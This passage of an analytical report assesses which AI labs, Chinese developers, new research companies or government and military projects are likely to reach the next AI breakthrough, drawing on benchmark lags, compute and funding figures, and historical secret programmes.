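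OpenAI's and Anthropic's results came closest together in theoretical computer science. Both companies found 3-SAT algorithms that disproved a conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Claude had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, going by the date given for OpenAI's work in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (*The New York Times*, 2026). OpenAI's model may have found its own proof even earlier, so Anthropic was not necessarily first. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes how both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. This result means, roughly, that some algebraic quantities that are easy to define take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to calculate.

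Publication dates can reflect business as much as research. Alpöge finished the Riemann proof on a Sunday night and asked Dario Amodei about announcing it, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Anthropic was about to list its shares, and the announcement came the day after the listing. A lab may also publish sooner because it expects a competitor to publish.

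The results were not all independent. Alpöge's own timeline of the Riemann proof begins with OpenAI's announcement of 6 October, so Anthropic probably benefited from a competitor's published work. The labs also don't report how many problems their models tried and failed to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly both had models that could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics, but counting each company's theorems would be a poor way to judge which is ahead.

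The absence of other labs from the table is also weak evidence. Google DeepMind may have no comparable result, may have used its chips for something else, or may be holding a result back. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) describes unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, separate from the cryptography work Anthropic had just published. Such reports show that an important finding can remain unpublished, but they don't help outsiders rank labs.

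Even the work that became public badly surprised experts. Mowshowitz notes that a week before the Riemann announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035. Some had probably not updated their forecasts for months, but a nine-year error suggests that outsiders had greatly underestimated the labs' internal models.

### From theorems to AI methods

OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had expected any proof to require them. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The transformer was also partly a synthesis, since attention already existed. Skill at combining known ideas could therefore be valuable in AI research.

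Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should work for anything with a definite test, including building better AI. His argument is persuasive for some kinds of AI research. A quarter of the methods in Barnett's catalogue were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which are easy to test. A system that finds a new algorithm for 3-SAT might well find more of these speedups.

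Other advances are harder to test than theorems. The transformer's full advantage, for instance, appeared only in large training runs. So the theorems are strong evidence of reasoning ability, moderate evidence that a lab can discover more efficient algorithms, and weak evidence that it will invent the next transformer. They are also little help in ranking OpenAI against Anthropic, because both labs have them.

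### Which claims about the order are firm?

When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, one important gap moved by nine points. Meta's Muse Wonder trailed Fable 5.2 by 21 points, more than twice that shift, so outsiders can safely say it was well behind the leaders on general ability in November. They can also safely say that Anthropic and OpenAI had two of the best public models, because these were at or near the top on both general indices and in Epoch AI's tests of real work.

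Anthropic's three-point lead over OpenAI is much less secure. Different tests or budgets could reverse it, and Epoch AI's index showed a tie. Google was only a point behind OpenAI on the Artificial Analysis index, but Kan and colleagues thought Gemini 4 Neon was overrated, so Google's distance from the other two is uncertain.

No public evidence shows which lab has the best internal model. To find out, an outside tester would need to run each lab's best internal model on the same private tasks, on the same day and with the same budget. This would compare only the models. A test of which lab is most likely to invent a new method would also have to include the researchers who use them.

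## Can newcomers and Chinese labs overtake the leaders?

A lead on public tests now rarely lasts more than a few months. Within two weeks of one another in February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released models that scored 155.9, 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's general index. Meta reached 155.1 in April. The main Chinese developers are further behind, but they have usually stayed within a year of the leaders with far less compute. Whether they could overtake the leaders depends on how they have kept up.

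### Measuring the lag

An analyst can estimate a lag by finding when the leaders first had a model as good as the follower's best. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google had passed that score by 18 November 2025, when it released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5, so Moonshot was at least five months behind.

The margin of error is wide. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of it, Moonshot would have been more than eight months behind, and at the top it would have been in the lead. (The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because errors in different models' scores seem to go up and down together.)

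The estimated lag also depends on how it is calculated. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average eight points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. But it also found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace gaining eight points would take nearly seven months.

These lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A follower may need much longer than that to reach the leader's present level, and that time can only be forecast. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, but the trend suggested that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April announcement.

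Lags also depend on the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short exercises. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it matched only a model from almost seven months earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found its general ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. According to Digital Watch, another CAISI test found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the US frontier by eight months.

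| Follower | Ability tested | Lag in months | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | General | 7 (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, October 2025 | General | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | General | 4 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 | AISI |
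| Kimi K3, July 2026 | General (Artificial Analysis index) | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | General (Epoch AI index) | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

Long tasks probably widen the gap because mistakes add up. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 32-step task in about half its attempts, while one that is right 95% of the time will finish about a fifth. Developers can also prepare their models for popular public tests. Kimi K3 came first at building web pages, but in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never gained full control of the target software in 41 attempts. The best models did so about 20 times.

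It is unclear whether lags are shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model of three periods: about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 for the first version of o1, and about five for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend is striking, but it rests on only three points, and the leaders had advanced further by the time open-weight models matched each one. The average lag in general ability, as measured by Epoch AI, rose slightly between 2025 and 2026. K3's release led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), yet by late October the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

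All of these figures compare release dates. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, so a follower that seems five months behind may be much further behind what a leading lab is using internally.

### How followers catch up

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. If better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need about 15 months to match the leader's model, even if it could use every new method. Chinese developers have often taken four to seven months. Over that time, better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about two to three, so these labs must be reducing it by another factor of three to six in some other way.

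The cheapest way to catch up is to copy published ideas, and even a partial description can be enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, despite limited public information.

Open-weight models let a newcomer skip much of the work of building a model. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, an American coding company, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. But the leaders benefit too, because they can study the same open models.

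Researchers who change jobs take unpublished know-how with them. In December 2025, Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Researchers also move to the leading labs, which can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, according to Epoch AI.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek did this openly with its own R1. R1 solved 79.8% of problems in a mathematics contest, and a smaller Alibaba model trained on R1's answers solved 72.6%. A much smaller one solved only 28.9%, so small models can learn only so much this way. About four billion tokens of answers can be enough for distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion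 tokens. Anson Ho, who weighed the evidence for Epoch AI, guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A saving of that size would close most of the gap in the calculation above.

### Why is the next result harder?

Suppose one research idea in ten works, and each idea costs $10 million to test. The leader spends about $100 million for each success. A follower that can see which idea worked spends only $10 million. It loses that advantage once it catches up, because it has nobody left to copy.

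Distillation has the same limit, because a model trained only on the answers of a leader's model has little chance of becoming much better than the leader's model. Its developer can improve it further with reinforcement learning, but then needs its own practice tasks and a lot of compute. The leader can also delay selling its best model or stop selling it.

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests they have real research programmes and don't just copy other labs. A lab that is close behind needs only one important idea to pass the leader. Anthropic was a follower in 2023 and had the top model on some tests by 2026, but by then it also had two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI. No lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute has yet done the same. Epoch AI found that every model to top its index since 2023 was American.

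### China's developers, money and chips

China has an unusually large number of capable AI developers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet companies, and Meituan is a food-delivery company. But several of the start-ups once known as China's "AI Tigers" have stopped building general-purpose models, according to Caixin Global (2025).

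Many people use Chinese models, but the developers earn little from them. In autumn 2026, six leading Chinese firms had annualised AI revenue of about $11 billion, compared with $105 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). ByteDance had about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot $1 billion and MiniMax $0.8 billion. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek at about $1 billion, but the research firm Rhodium Group estimates half that, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access and exclude other AI income.

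Open weights are one reason for the low revenue, since anyone with enough chips can sell access to the same model. Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, and within 20 days its share of the model's use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, fell from 88% to 22%. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* reports these figures, along with Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek gets only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Open weights also help research. DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training, partly because other companies serve so many of its users.

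Money has recently become less of a problem for Chinese labs. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, up from about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025. Rhodium expects Chinese companies to invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

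Chips are harder to get, because American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy. Epoch AI read more than 1,600 Chinese job advertisements and concluded that the labs still rely on Nvidia chips while exploring Chinese ones. Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, which shows that the switch is possible, but not how much time and money it took. Ho thinks the gap in compute is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, even though Chinese companies can rent chips abroad and some smuggle them.

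### Methods that came from China

Chinese developers have also invented methods that others now use. In 2021, researchers at Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen, published rotary position embeddings, a way to represent word order in a transformer. Meta used this method in Llama, and OpenAI used it in an open-weight model it released in 2025. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which Moonshot used in Kimi K2 and the French company Mistral used in one of its models.

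DeepSeek also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that many developers of open models have adopted. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right and each right answer earns 1, the average is 0.25. Right answers are therefore 0.75 above the average and wrong ones 0.25 below it. The algorithm makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these differences. The standard version also divides the differences by the spread of the rewards. An older method needed a second large network to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves the computation needed to train that network.

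These inventions are good evidence that Chinese labs can produce important methods with limited compute. None has yet changed the field's direction as much as the transformer or o1 did. The leading American labs rarely describe how they build their best models, so it is hard to know how much they rely on these inventions.

### Does a wide field make a surprise more likely?

Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China's many developers increase the chance of a surprise and that its position does not depend on any one company. Having many developers does help if they try different things. For example, if twelve labs each have a 3% chance of making a particular breakthrough, there is a 31% chance that at least one of them will make it. A forecaster who considered only the best of the twelve would miss most of that chance.

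But a shortage of chips affects all twelve labs at once, and dividing a limited supply among them leaves each with fewer. If an idea can be shown to work only on 50,000 chips, and no Chinese lab can spare that many, the chance that any of them will make the breakthrough is close to zero, however many labs there are. The twelve may also be working on the same few ideas, as DeepSeek and Moonshot were when they released reasoning models on the same day.

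Which argument is stronger depends on the kind of breakthrough. Several Chinese developers could afford the roughly 1,000 H100s that Barnett expects a typical new pretraining method to need in 2028, so the large number of developers should matter a lot for inventing methods. Scarce compute should matter more when labs are scaling up a known method. Forecasters should therefore give Chinese labs a much better chance of publishing the next important idea than of being first to train the most capable model with it.

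### New research companies

Some of the best-known researchers in AI have left large labs to pursue their own ideas. The table covers five of their companies. The staff numbers come from press reports early in each company's life.

| Company | Founders | Main funding | Early staff | First public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever and others | $3 billion, 2024–25 | About 20 | None by the end of 2025 |
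| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI, and others | $2 billion, 2025 | About 30 | Tinker, a service for adapting open-weight models |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, formerly of DeepMind | About $2 billion, 2025 | About 60 | Asimov, an agent that answers questions about a company's code |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun and others | About $1 billion, 2026 | – | None at the time of its funding |
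| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | About $1 billion, 2026 | – | None at the time of its funding |

By November 2026, none of the five had made one of the strongest public models. Reflection set out to build leading open-weight models in the United States, but the best such models were still Chinese. Safe Superintelligence has said it will not sell products before it reaches its goal, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether its research is going well or badly.

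These funding rounds totalled about $9 billion, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 H100s could be rented for about 14 months with $2 billion, leaving nothing for salaries. That is plenty for testing new methods but too little to compete for long on scale. The new companies' best hope is to find something the leaders have overlooked, then raise much more money before they copy it.

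OpenAI and Anthropic both started small. OpenAI began in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges but received only about $130 million in donations. It worked on video games and a robot hand before it presented GPT-3, about four and a half years after its founding. Safe Superintelligence will reach that age at the end of 2028. Anthropic was faster: it raised $124 million in 2021 and had trained its first Claude by the following spring, helped by founders who had already built GPT-3. Sutskever and Murati have similar experience.

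The comparison makes the newcomers look more successful than they are because it leaves out companies that had famous founders and failed, as Inflection AI did. Adept, which David Luan started with two inventors of the transformer, raised about $415 million before Amazon hired its leaders in 2024. Element AI, co-founded by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, raised more than $250 million and was worth roughly that amount when ServiceNow bought it in 2020. Calculating a success rate would require a list of every AI research company that had raised at least, say, $100 million, including those now forgotten.

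Entry has also become more expensive. A leading training run cost a few million dollars in 2020, while building a leading system now costs hundreds of millions. Newcomers struggle to keep people, too. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025, and several of Thinking Machines' founders went to Meta or OpenAI.

### What can universities still do first?

Universities are most likely to be first at inventing methods. In 2015 and 2020, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley developed diffusion models, which learn to make an image by removing noise step by step. OpenAI and others later used these models to build image generators. In 2023, a Stanford group published direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's choices between two answers without first training a separate network to predict those choices. Meta later used this method to train Llama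 3.

Experiments that a university could afford showed the value of both ideas. Universities can also afford to develop faster algorithms, mathematical explanations of why training works, and new tests, which influence what the labs try to improve. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, developed ExploitBench, the test on which Kimi K3 did poorly.

AI research agents could help universities, at least on problems with a clear test. Anthropic's experiment with such agents was cheap enough for a university group to run something similar, but the group would have to use released models, while the labs could use better ones internally. If thousands of cheap agents search the same problems, universities will also face more competition for the small, easily tested improvements they used to find first. Their best chance may be to work on questions that the labs have little commercial reason to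 study.

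## Could a military or government project get there first?

Much of the university research that founded AI had military funding. In 1963 the US Defense Department's research agency, now DARPA, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million for computing research, including the work of its AI group. The agency soon supported Stanford and Carnegie Mellon too, and for most of the 1960s it let researchers choose their own problems.

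A government rarely gets to a breakthrough first by paying others to do the research. When it funds a university, the university makes the advance and usually publishes it, so other countries can read about it. A military that buys a finished model gets only what the seller chooses to offer. To be first, a government would have to do the work in its own laboratories or take control of someone else's.

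### Sixty years of military funding

In 1969 Congress told the military to pay only for research with a direct military purpose, and DARPA began to set more specific goals. Its most ambitious attempt to meet them was Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle for the army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system for the navy, all built on the same faster computers and better AI. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe in *Strategic Computing* (2002) how the programme advanced parallel computing and speech recognition but fell far short of the machine intelligence it was meant to produce. DARPA gave up on the army vehicle at the end of the 1980s.

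Looser government support did better. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, which developers still use to work out how each weight in a network should change. In 2004, DARPA's prize for a driverless desert race attracted 15 finalists, none of which got further than 12 kilometres. Five vehicles finished the following year, and Google hired several of the people who built them.

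None of the seven major advances since 2012 came from a government laboratory. Nine projects in a 2020 survey of groups working towards AGI had military links, but having such links is very different from a military building a leading model itself.

### What the United States spends now

The Pentagon has asked for enough money to become a serious owner of AI chips. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a request for $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for the "AI Arsenal", a set of secure, government-owned data centres. AI data centres cost very roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. If the Pentagon spent the whole sum on data centres and their chips, it would get about 540,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025.

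Congress may not provide the money. At least part of it depends on a separate $350 billion military package, which had not passed by mid-November (Mesa, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*, 2026). A week later, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said a package of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senators had moved nearly $69 billion of the requested money into the ordinary defence budget, but their priorities were missile defence, drones and munitions.

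A larger request, of up to $54.6 billion, is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Most of this money would probably buy and improve drones rather than fund AI research, although the Pentagon classifies it all as research and development. The Pentagon's acting comptroller said that the wider $70 billion drone budget was "all going into existing systems and technologies" (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026).

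The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The department has requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers in fiscal 2027, after receiving nothing for them in 2026, according to its budget documents. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, notes that the House had signalled it would leave this money out. The department also relies on companies for its machines. Nvidia and Oracle are its partners in Solstice, a machine planned to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 230,000 H100s.

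| Spending | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, capital spending in 2026 | About $740 billion | Companies' plans, including some non-AI projects |
| Pentagon, AI Arsenal, fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | Request |
| Energy Department, AI supercomputers, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Request |
| Anthropic, compute, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Spent |
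| Chinese military, published AI contracts, 2023–24 | $0.5 billion | Awarded; excludes secret contracts |

The first row uses the spending plans that Fortune reported in October 2026, taking the top of the range for Alphabet and Meta. At that rate, the four companies would spend as much as the AI Arsenal request in about two weeks, and as much as the Energy Department's request in 14 hours.

### What China's military buys

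Researchers know less about China, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards with a stated value totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. Anthropic spent the combined value of these awards on compute every five days in the third quarter of 2026.

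The organisations that won the most contracts were state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were firms that reported no state ownership. The number of awards published between May and December was a fifth higher in 2024 than in 2023. The data leave out classified purchases, so the true number of awards could be much higher.

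The PLA's requests may be more informative than its spending. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe requests for systems that use DeepSeek's models to translate documents, analyse flight paths and coordinate groups of unmanned vehicles. One PLA laboratory wanted 16 H100s to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that, as far as they know, commercial labs, not the government, are developing China's most capable models.

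This is fairly good evidence that ordinary PLA units have nothing better of their own. It is weaker evidence about the PLA as a whole, because a secret programme would probably not share its models with a unit that needed a translator.

The largest computing purchase in the open records is also small by the standards of leading labs. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a press release from a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, covers more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-node cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. If each node had eight AI chips, a common arrangement, the cluster had about 3,800 chips. That is enough to invent a training method, but far too few to match the largest American labs.

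### Staff, data and secrecy

Governments would struggle to hire the people they need. Most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $197,000 a year in salary, while Anthropic's average employee costs the company that much in under two months. A government can pay contractors more, and some researchers would accept less out of patriotism. But many of the labs' researchers are foreign citizens, who usually cannot get an American security clearance.

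Militaries have data that companies lack, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and recordings from weapons in combat. These should help a military build better targeting or surveillance systems. They are less useful for a general model, which learns mainly from text and code. Companies also have a growing stock of records from people using their coding agents.

A government has an advantage in keeping research secret because it can imprison people who reveal classified work, while a lab can usually only dismiss or sue them. But secrecy also slows research, because researchers on classified projects often cannot discuss a problem with colleagues outside their project. This limits the kind of conversation across fields that Hollingsworth found at successful institutes.

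### Buying models from the labs

The US military gets leading models by paying for them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is about a week of Anthropic's recent compute spending, so the contracts give the Pentagon little financial influence over what the labs build.

They also led to a fight over terms of use. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Officials threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using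 Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court, and OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks.

CSET researchers think such conflicts and slow purchasing are weakening the American position, although they still see a US advantage in computing power, according to The Decoder. Money for software has also been short. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026), Adam Lackey points out that two presidential directives in June ordered faster adoption of AI, but an $87.6 billion emergency budget request that followed included no dedicated money for the software. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the military, an interest he declares.

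The dispute shows that the Pentagon could not simply take what it wanted, at least in peacetime. It also suggests that the government did not have an equally good model of its own. Officials with such a model would have had less reason to fight publicly over Claude, unless they wanted to hide the model or needed Claude for different work.

The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October 2026 is a task force, not a government laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and talk to companies, consumers and religious groups (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). A few days earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. The vice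 president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). A bipartisan Senate bill would go a little further by adding reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### How large could a national project be?

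A government that wanted to lead could start a national project, usually compared to the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended one in November 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that by about 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed one.

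In July 2025, Epoch AI published *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), which estimates how much computation such a project could perform. In their most expensive years, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American economic output and the Apollo programme 0.8%, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion today. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at Apollo's peak level, with 80% spent on hardware. They also assumed that chips would give 30% more computation per dollar each year. The chips bought this way could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

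Berg and Ho then estimated that, even without such a project, American companies were likely to buy chips equivalent to about 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. From the two results, they concluded that a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

Such a cluster would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was possible because companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

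Private spending has since overtaken the budget in this calculation. The four largest spenders plan to invest about three times Apollo's share in 2026 alone. A government spending at Apollo's rate would therefore have to gain its advantage by combining chips that competing companies now hold separately. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four or five times as much compute, so training runs would reach a given size about a year sooner. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, a fivefold increase in compute is similarly worth about 11 months of better methods.

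Even that may be too optimistic. Before training a much larger model, a lab has to train a series of smaller ones, which Berg and Ho acknowledge takes time. It is also unclear what a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be for, when Anthropic has advanced the state of the art with fewer than 10²⁶. The extra chips might be more useful for experiments. Merging OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would also put researchers who now try different ideas under one set of managers, which would make an unexpected invention less likely.

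Berg and Ho did not predict that a government project would happen. A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* gives one of the better reasons to expect one. The commenter argues that advanced AI needs huge computing clusters, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas electricity and the internet had no single hard step for a government to control. But by December 2026 the US government had answered Aschenbrenner's question with a coordinating task force and a voluntary accord.

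### Would rivals sabotage it?

A national project would also be a target. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would let another build superintelligence alone. Rivals would have reason to stop the project first, because the leading state could either lose control of its system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. They could corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes relations between the major AI powers.

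If they are right, a government is less likely to finish first than its resources suggest, and its chances fall further the more openly it bids for dominance.

The history they cite is mixed, however. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the states that attacked them. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would risk war with a nuclear power.

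AI is also harder to sabotage in some ways. A state can destroy a building, but the researchers would still know their methods and would probably have copies of the weights elsewhere. Rivals would have to recognise the decisive training run in time, and outsiders cannot tell which lab has the best internal model today. The threat of sabotage is therefore a reason to expect delays to a national project, but not a strong reason to rule one out. Companies face the same threat, since a rival would fear a superintelligent system whoever owned it.

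### Taking over a company, or stealing from one

A government could take control of a company more quickly than it could build a laboratory. It could demand access to internal models, decide who may use them, or direct the research itself. China's government faces fewer legal obstacles to this than America's. Forecasters should specify in advance whether a breakthrough made under state control would count as the company's or the state's, because the researchers and chips would be the same.

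A state could also steal a model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls all the leading American labs "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. There is some public evidence for this, but less than that phrase suggests. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China.

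Theft alone is more likely to shorten a state's lag than to put it in first place. A state that copied the weights of the best internal model would briefly match the model's owner, then fall behind unless it could improve the model faster. That would take enough chips to run thousands of copies as researchers, and chips are what China lacks most. Stolen research plans might be more useful than weights to a state that already had good researchers, because they would show which ideas had failed.

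### Could a secret project stay hidden?

States have kept large programmes secret before, though usually not from everyone:

| Programme | Staff | How long it stayed secret | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | About 130,000 at its peak | About three years, but Soviet spies were inside | The bombing of Hiroshima |
| Public-key cryptography, Britain | A few mathematicians | 24 years | The government announced it |
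| F-117 stealth aircraft, United States | Thousands | Seven years after its first flight | The government announced it |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Tens of thousands | About 15 years for its full scale | Defectors |

The British case is the most worrying for a forecaster. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method in 1977, and the public gave them the credit until 1997. Cocks needed no equipment that anyone could have photographed. (The table also includes only secrets that eventually came out, so it may understate how well states can keep them.)

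An AI method could stay hidden in much the same way. A typical new pretraining method in 2028 may need roughly 1,000 H100s, which would use about 1.3 megawatts, no more than a large office complex. A state could buy the chips through ordinary suppliers, and nobody would notice if 20 researchers stopped publishing.

Scaling up is much harder to hide. A programme as large as Anthropic's at the end of 2025 would use about 1.3 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. The chips would have to come from a few manufacturers. The spending would also be conspicuous, at least in the United States, which publishes its total intelligence budget of a little over $100 billion a year. A secret lab that spent as much on compute as Anthropic did in the third quarter would use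 more than a third of that.

A state could hide what a data centre is used for more easily than it could hide the building. It could rent part of a commercial data centre, where satellite images would not show who was using the chips. WireScreen found a Chinese military contract for about $2.8 million of computing time. The supplier kept the chips and the military sent in its jobs, so there was no shipment to trace.

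A sudden halt in published research used to be a useful sign of a secret government project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. This sign has lost most of its value in AI because the leading companies have stopped publishing too. Competitors and recruiters would still notice if several hundred well-known researchers left their jobs and did not reappear, though they would probably notice sooner in California than in Beijing.

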